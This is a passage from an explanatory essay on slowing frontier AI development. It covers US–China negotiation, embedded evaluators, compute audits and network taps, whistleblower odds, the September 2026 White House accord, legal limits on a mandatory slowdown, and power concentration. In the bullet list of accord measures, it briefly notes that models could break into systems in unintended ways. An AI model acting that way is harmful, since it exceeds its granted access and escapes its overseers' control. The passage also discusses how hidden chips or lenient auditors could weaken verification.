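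Lifland thinks Amodei expects far too much from a slowdown in the US alone. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

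A pause would be a believable signal because it requires a sacrifice. It is also a gamble, because it uses up the limited time that the US can lose. If the US paused for four months while it negotiated and got nothing, it would have used a third of the AI Futures Project's 12-month allowance, or two thirds of the shorter six-month one. A half-speed limit would send a weaker signal but use up the allowance half as fast.

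Amodei welcomed White House steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But in early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down proposals for closer cooperation, despite progress at a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping. A hotline can help after an accident, but it gives neither country a way to check whether the other is slowing down.

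### Making restraint believable

Embedded evaluators are the most developed answer within companies. Constantin says the evaluators at Anthropic have their own desks, badges and laptops, and may publish their findings. Amodei wants evaluators to check whether a company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they are trained. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators.

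Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf objects that banks put up with supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose large fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Pay is a particular problem, because an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company's employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job there. But if the AI industry pays evaluators as much as its own staff, they depend on the companies they are judging. Karpf also cites the critic SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

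These are strong reasons to establish evaluators by law, with pay that doesn't come from the company they inspect and access that the company can't revoke. But even weak evaluators can be useful to competitors. Anthropic's evaluators don't need any power over Anthropic to be useful to OpenAI, as long as they can report publicly if Anthropic breaks an agreement.

Audits of computing are narrower and leave less to judgment. The AI Futures Project suggests supporting inspectors with software that gives cryptographic evidence of what a chip has been running. A company would probably have to tamper with the hardware in its own data centers to fake this evidence. AI systems could also do some of the auditing. They could examine trade secrets without passing them to a competitor, because inspectors could wipe their memory afterwards.

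Whistleblowers might be enough for simple rules if the penalties were harsh. Suppose 200 employees know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99^200

or about 87%. If only 20 people know, it falls to about 18%. This method therefore gets weaker as AI takes over research, because a company needs fewer people to run a secret project.

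Two governments would need stronger ways to check each other, since a state can tamper with its own equipment and punish its own whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project suggests devices called network taps, which would measure the data moving between chips. Chips usually exchange far more data when training a model than when answering customers, so a tap could help distinguish the two. Governments could also refit data centers so that the centers can run finished models but not train new ones. Someone would still have to develop and test much of this equipment and persuade both countries to trust it.

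Even excellent taps wouldn't detect chips in a building that nobody knows about. Hidden chips matter most under strict limits. If the rules allow a country to use half its declared computing for research, a hidden stock equal to 5% of its declared computing increases its research computing by a tenth. If the rules allow only 5%, the same hidden stock doubles it. Allowing more research therefore makes a limit easier for countries to trust, but also makes it less effective.

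### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

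- Internal controls monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure their models don't break into systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
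- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The document leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law later.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI. A company could comply while doubling its research computing every few months and using each new model immediately to build the next. The accord also created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

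The accord could still make a later speed limit easier to enforce, because outside auditors and board committees would have to exist before anyone could rely on them to check a company's use of computing. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but an auditor who visits to assess controls may see much less than one with a desk and a company laptop. If the rules let each company choose its type of auditor, those with the most to hide could choose the least intrusive.

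The public seems to want more. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September in which 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but didn't say who would be on it or what powers it would have.

### Whether US law allows a mandatory speed

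The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already impose a slowdown, but says Congress might need to approve some of the project's proposals and a new agency with the power to compel audits.

Existing laws give the government several partial powers over AI development. The Commerce Department used export controls in June to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, which shows how quickly officials can restrict a company. But export controls are meant to govern who gets a technology, and a company staffed by Americans could keep developing it. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report very large training runs, but this did not limit the size of the runs, and Trump revoked the order in 2025.

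The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. Karpf cites its former chair, Lina Khan, who thinks it could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. The commission could plausibly punish a company that advertised a waiting period and secretly ignored it. That would make voluntary promises more believable, but it wouldn't oblige any company to make them.

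No US law clearly lets an agency set a speed for AI research and adjust it as risk changes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make certain decisions of great economic and political importance. A lasting limit on one of the country's largest industries would almost certainly be challenged on that ground. An emergency order might survive long enough to impose a short pause, but an adjustable speed limit that lasts for years probably needs a new law. Amodei's November proposals are for legislation, so he appears to want a new law.

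### Who controls the brake

A government with the power to slow AI companies can use it to favor some of them. Amodei wants any decision to block a release or internal training to go through a defined process, so that it isn't arbitrary or secret. Lifland supports giving the government this power, although he sees many huge problems with it. He thinks contested judgments are unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so poor, and that companies would judge their own work less well than the government would.

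The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that this led to special treatment for OpenAI on safety. But if officials had been deciding which company could train its next model, every decision in OpenAI's favor would have looked suspicious, and its competitors would have had reason to start donating.

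Race models can make concentrating power look like a solution. In the example from *Racing to the Precipice*, reducing five companies to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%, even when all the companies have full information. A government that took this literally might merge the leading companies or license only a couple of them. Those companies, perhaps together with the officials who licensed them, would then control an extremely powerful technology, and the model leaves out any harm they could deliberately do with it.

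Racing can also concentrate power, since the first company to automate its research could pull far ahead of everyone else. A speed limit could prevent that if it applied to government projects too. If the military or an intelligence agency were exempt, the limit would hold back private companies while the state built more capable systems in secret. Foreign governments would also have no reason to believe that the US had slowed down.
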